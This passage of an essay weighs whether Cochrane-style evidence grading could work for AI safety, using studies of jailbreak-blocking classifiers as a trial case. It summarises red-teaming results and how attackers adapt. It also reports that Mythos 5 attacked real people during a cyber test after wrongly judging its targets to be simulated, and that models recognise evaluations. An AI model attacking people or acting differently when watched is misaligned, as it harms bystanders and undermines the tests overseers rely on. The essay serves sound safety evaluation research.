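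The developers are right that they have the best data, but that doesn't make them the best judges of it. The drug trials in a Cochrane review also come largely from manufacturers, but people outside those companies appraise them.

### The summaries compared

None of these summaries combines a documented search for evidence, ratings of certainty and instructions for engineers.

| Summary | Main readers | Who wrote it | Choice of evidence | Certainty | Recommendations | Updates | Use by developers |
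|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report and update by Bengio and colleagues | Policymakers | Independent experts, with a secretariat from AISI and Mila | Writers' selection, with outside review | In words | None on policy | Yearly, with updates between | Companies reviewed the report; effect on practice unknown |
| Reports by the Frontier Model Forum | Developers | The developers' industry body | Members' practices and expert discussion | In words, with known limitations | Mostly describes practice | Separate reports by topic | Describes what members already do |
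| METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* | Developers and policymakers | A non-profit evaluator | Published company policies | Not graded | Mostly describes policies | First version 2024, revised December 2025 | Unknown |
| EU code of practice | Companies that provide general-purpose models | Independent experts, for the European Commission | Expert drafting and consultation | Not graded | Yes, linked to a law | First edition 2025 | Signatories must supply a safety framework |
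| Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Organisations training or testing capable agents | Three US agencies | Mostly existing security guidance | Not graded | Yes, ten voluntary practices | First version October 2026 | Too early to tell |
| *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* | Researchers | Researchers | Current lines of research | Not graded | Describes research | Yearly | Unknown |

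## An attempt to pool and grade AI safety evidence

No existing summary of AI safety practice pools results and rates their certainty the way a Cochrane review does. The simplest way to find out whether anyone could do this is to try it on one question.

Many developers add classifiers to their language models. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that reads the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. Do classifiers reduce harmful answers, and how many harmless requests do they block?

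The population is language models that the public can use, along with the people who try to misuse them. The intervention is one or more classifiers, and the comparison is the same model without them. The outcomes are the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer and the share of harmless requests that the system refuses.

Four studies are enough for a trial run, though a real review would need a protocol, a full search and two screeners. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran two of the studies. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sent thousands of disguised requests to a Claude model with and without classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) paid people to attack a series of improved versions of the classifiers. The other two are academic. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari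 (2026) put a classifier called Jev in front of a small open model. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried ten kinds of jailbreak against several filters.

| Study | Model protected | Test | Grader | Harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5,681 disguised versions of ten chemical weapons questions | Language model with a checklist | Answers fell from 86% to under 5% | Up 0.38 points in 5,000 ordinary conversations |
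| Cunningham and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 198,000 attempts by paid attackers | Language model with a checklist | One serious breach; no unprotected model for comparison | 0.05% of all ordinary traffic |
| Cognetti and Krishnamachari | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 720 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, undisguised | Keyword search for refusals | Answers fell from 73.2% to 2.4% | Rose from 1.2% to 10.8% |
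| Xin and colleagues | Seven older models | 417 harmful prompts, each with a harmless twin | Language model | For one attack on one model, 0% to 57% got past, depending on the filter | Room for improvement, by the team's own account |

### Why an average would mislead

The first and third rows are the clearest candidates for pooling, since both compare the same requests with and without a classifier. Taking the first result as exactly 5%, the risk ratios are 0.06 and 0.03. Combining them with the inverse-variance method gives 0.056, with a confidence interval of 0.050 to 0.063. On this estimate, classifiers would prevent about 94% of harmful answers, give or take a percentage point.

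That precision is false. The Anthropic test gets 94% of the weight because it has 5,681 attempts, but these are variations on only ten questions. A classifier that recognises one version of a question will probably recognise many others, so each extra version adds little information. Statisticians correct for this with a formula for the effective sample size:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

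Here n is the number of attempts, m is the number per question, and ρ is the correlation between results on the same question. If ρ is 0.1, which is only an assumption, the 5,681 attempts carry about as much information as 98 independent ones. The test's own interval widens from roughly 0.05–0.07 to 0.02–0.14, its share of the weight drops to 23%, and the pooled ratio moves to 0.037. Running the same prompts several times would create the same problem.

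The studies also define a harmful answer differently. Cognetti and Krishnamachari count anything that isn't a refusal. Sharma and colleagues require the answer to cover at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues count a serious breach only when one attack gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. A vague reply to a dangerous question could therefore count as harmful in the university test but not in either of Anthropic's.

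The starting risk is a bigger problem. In a second test by Sharma and colleagues, on a sample of requests from paid attackers, the model without classifiers gave harmful answers only 14% of the time, and classifiers cut this to 0.5%. The attackers had often reworded their questions so much that the answers were no longer dangerous. The risk ratio is close to the one for the 5,681 attempts, but the classifiers stopped about 81 harmful answers per 100 requests in that test and fewer than 14 in this one. A doctor can look up how often people over 70 break a bone and apply a ratio to that, but nobody knows how often real attackers would succeed against an unprotected model.

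Classifiers don't have a standard dose either, because each one produces a score and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks a request. The version that withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it very hard for Anthropic to sell. The increase of 0.38 points was measured on a later version, which covered only chemical weapons and which the paid attackers never targeted. Readers could easily attribute the 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points to the same system. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a less strict setting that checked the model's answer when the request was doubtful. It refused 4.0% of harmless prompts instead of 10.8%, but let through 5.6% of harmful ones instead of 2.4%.

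The refusal figures are no easier to combine. The university team's harmless prompts come from a test set of questions that sound dangerous, such as how to choke an opponent in judo, so the 10.8% refusal rate is far above what ordinary users would see. Anthropic's figures come from ordinary traffic, where a tiny average could hide a high rate among chemists and biologists. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because too many were false alarms.

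Pooling is therefore not justified. Critics of Cochrane's antibody review objected to averaging results across different drugs, but those trials at least shared established scales for memory and dementia.

### Graders, developers and missing results

Reviewers can still rate the evidence without an average, starting with the risk of bias. All four studies rely on automated graders. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) finds that two language models used as judges agree closely on when a model refuses too much but differ substantially on when it has complied with a harmful request. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) argues that graders systematically overstate attackers' success, because a disguised request often produces an answer that sounds harmful but strays from the original question. Anthropic's paid attackers exploited a similar weakness by getting very long answers, which matched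 more of the checklist.

These errors matter less when the effect is large. A member of the university team read 40 of the answers that the keyword search had counted as harmful and found that six were safe. If the same share (15%) of all the unprotected model's "harmful" answers were safe, and none of the protected model's were, correcting the counts would raise the risk ratio only from 0.032 to 0.038. But an engineer choosing between classifiers that let through 2% and 3% of attacks couldn't rely on such a grader.

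Developers testing their own products is a familiar problem from drug trials, and in AI safety the developer sometimes supplies the grader as well. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers had Claude assess the safety of its own conversations. It flagged 78% of those that a stronger Anthropic classifier flagged, with 1% false positives. This measures agreement between two of the company's systems, so it can't reveal harmful conversations that both missed. The method also only flags conversations, so the study wouldn't qualify for a review of blocking. The academic teams have no product to defend, but they tested small or older models, so a reviewer who wants independent evidence has to accept that it covers models that matter less.

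Unfavourable results are hard to find. A regulator had a record of antidepressant trials that journals never published, so researchers could count them. AI safety has no comparable register, so a developer can drop a classifier that fails without leaving any record of it. The least favourable result for classifiers appears in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), where one kind of attack still succeeded more than half the time against two off-the-shelf products. That paper promotes a different defence, so a poor result for classifiers supported its argument.

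Much AI research also appears first as preprints. In *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, Mai, Quy and colleagues (2026) reviewed methods for routing queries and tasks to different parts of AI systems. About two-thirds of the papers they reviewed from 2024 to 2026 were preprints. They had to drop 14 reports that authors or preprint servers had withdrawn, nine of them for errors in the methods or results. Excluding all preprints would have removed most of the recent evidence.

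### Adaptive attackers, old models and models that recognise tests

A drug that helped broken bones heal last year will still work this year, but people who attack AI systems read the papers and change their methods. Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past the previous generation of classifiers, and they built new versions to stop them. The older system had 13 serious breaches in about 695,000 attempts, and the newest had one in about 198,000. If the newest system were no better than the older one, we would expect about four breaches in 198,000 attempts, and would see one or none about 12% of the time. The newest system is plausibly better, but there were too few breaches to establish that.

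Results also depend on who the attackers are. No paid attacker found a technique that worked on every question against an intermediate version, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with automated tools and a lot of effort. In July 2026 Anthropic gave its Fable 5 model another classifier, which blocks one known jailbreak "in over 99% of cases" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure can't be used to predict how well the classifier will block new techniques.

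Time may be a better measure than percentages when attackers adapt, but a reviewer can't average the two. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025, reports how long AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards. The time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, but every system remained vulnerable.

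The models in these tests are already old. Since the first study, Anthropic has moved from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Cunningham and colleagues argue that resistance to attack depends mainly on the classifier, not the model behind it, so some of the older results may still apply, although Anthropic keeps changing its classifiers too.

Evidence from tests is also indirect when a model recognises that it is being tested, because it may behave differently in ordinary use. A drug trial would have the same problem if patients took their tablets only before a clinic visit. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

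A model that notices a test doesn't always change its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a lower figure than AISI's, taken from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made. AISI's figure includes cases where the model merely considered that it might be in a test. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changes, or in which direction. Reviewers would need to know both to decide how far to lower a rating.

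In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, the earlier Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model seems to believe about the scenario. If a model recognises a test, that should therefore lower confidence in good results more than in bad ones.

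The effect on the classifier question is probably modest, because a separate classifier judges text and doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. But a model that refuses more readily when a prompt looks like a test will seem safer than it is when tested without a classifier, so the test will understate how much the classifier adds.

### The ratings

The evidence can start with a rating of "high" because, in the better tests, the same model receives identical requests with and without a classifier. This controls for other differences at least as well as randomisation does.

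| Claim | Levels taken off | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers reduce harmful answers to known kinds of attack | One for bias | Moderate |
| Classifiers stop most determined attackers from misusing current models | One each for bias, indirectness and imprecision | Very low |
| Classifiers refuse some harmless requests | None; developers have no reason to exaggerate this | High |
| Classifiers refuse fewer than 1 in 200 ordinary requests | One for bias, one for indirectness | Low |

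Another reviewer could reasonably raise or lower some of these ratings by a level. A panel could still recommend classifiers for a model that might help someone build a weapon, since refusing a few chemistry questions does little harm by comparison. But the panel couldn't tell an engineer which classifier to use or where to set the threshold.

### What earlier reviewers did

Larger reviews have run into the same obstacles. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies on language model testing and safety failures. They did not pool the results because the benchmarks, assumptions about attackers and automated judges varied too much. They found no safety protocol that developers applied consistently across the leading models. They also cite a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

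Ulurmak and Kurban labelled studies as high, moderate or low confidence, and they describe these labels as aids to comparison, not formal grades. The labels depend largely on peer review and detailed reporting, so they would not distinguish a sound test from a bad one that was described well. Ulurmak and Kurban leave independent screening by two people to future updates.

Mai and colleagues adapted GRADE for their 2,289 studies and rated every comparison of performance low or very low. They started these comparisons at low because papers choose their own baselines, so none could end higher without a reason to raise it. It is more useful to know that 38% of the comparisons they appraised had a high risk of bias, and that only a quarter of the experimental papers reported how much results varied between repeated runs. A reviewer needs that figure to weight a study in a meta-analysis.

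Selective reporting also changed their results. Among papers on "soft" routing, which blends several components instead of choosing one, 47% didn't report how much computation they used. Of those that did, 43% claimed a reduction, which is only 22% of all the soft routing papers.

Others want a ranking of evidence designed for AI. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) proposes separate hierarchies for internal validity, whether a result comes from the intended design rather than something else, and external validity, whether it holds outside the test. The levels run from basic metrics to continuous monitoring in use. The paper is about bias in AI systems, but the distinction suits classifiers too. Sending a model identical prompts with and without a classifier gives good internal validity, while testing on ordinary traffic gives better external validity. GRADE already covers much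 of this under risk of bias and indirectness, so a new hierarchy might add little beyond a reminder to monitor systems after release.

### Would a Cochrane for AI safety work?

One proposal in AI safety is to begin with evidence gap maps, which can be quicker to produce than full reviews. An illustrative map, with invented ratings, plotted policies such as subsidies and treaties against the data, algorithms and computing power they might affect. One respondent argued that gap maps suit fields that have agreed on the outcomes they want, and that it is unclear what those outcomes would be in AI safety, but accepted that a map could at least show whether anyone had tried something.

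The classifier question mostly supports the proposal. The studies measure different outcomes, so their results can't be averaged, but a map can give each outcome its own column. The four studies would fill the column for test prompts and add two entries to the one for paid attackers. The column for misuse prevented in the real world would be empty, which is worth knowing because the other outcomes are surrogates for that one, as bone density is for fractures.

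To improve measurement, Ulurmak and Kurban want researchers to set a limit on attack attempts in advance, tie results to an exact model version, and report sources clearly. On this view, a reviewing body can't do much until there are shared tests and reporting rules. Those tests and rules would have removed several of the obstacles here, including the different definitions of a harmful answer, but they wouldn't have stopped attackers from adapting or made companies publish their failures. Medicine didn't wait for perfect trials, and in 1981 Patricia Crowley was reviewing four trials of steroids given before premature birth. But those trials all counted babies who died, while tests of classifiers have no outcome that simple.

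A more serious objection is that the evidence goes out of date quickly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They acknowledge that a one-off review captures the field only at the time of the search, which for them was 1 November 2023. They also left out most preprints, where AI safety research often appears first. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers, and these would be little help to someone protecting a chatbot from misuse.

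The time a review takes is less of an obstacle than it was. Mai and colleagues searched for papers up to 25 September 2026 and dated their own paper two months later. AI tools helped them screen papers and extract data. The WHO's living guideline kept up with COVID-19 drugs when many recommendations lasted less than a year. Some findings also still hold after the models tested are replaced. Classifiers reduced harmful answers in studies published in 2025 and 2026, although the exact percentages would not reliably predict the results for either company's next release.

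Reviewers of AI research can also rerun experiments, which medical reviewers cannot do. Cognetti and Krishnamachari published their code and results for each prompt, so a reviewer could send the same 970 prompts to a newer model and use a better grader. But nobody outside Anthropic could repeat its test on ordinary users' conversations without the company's help.
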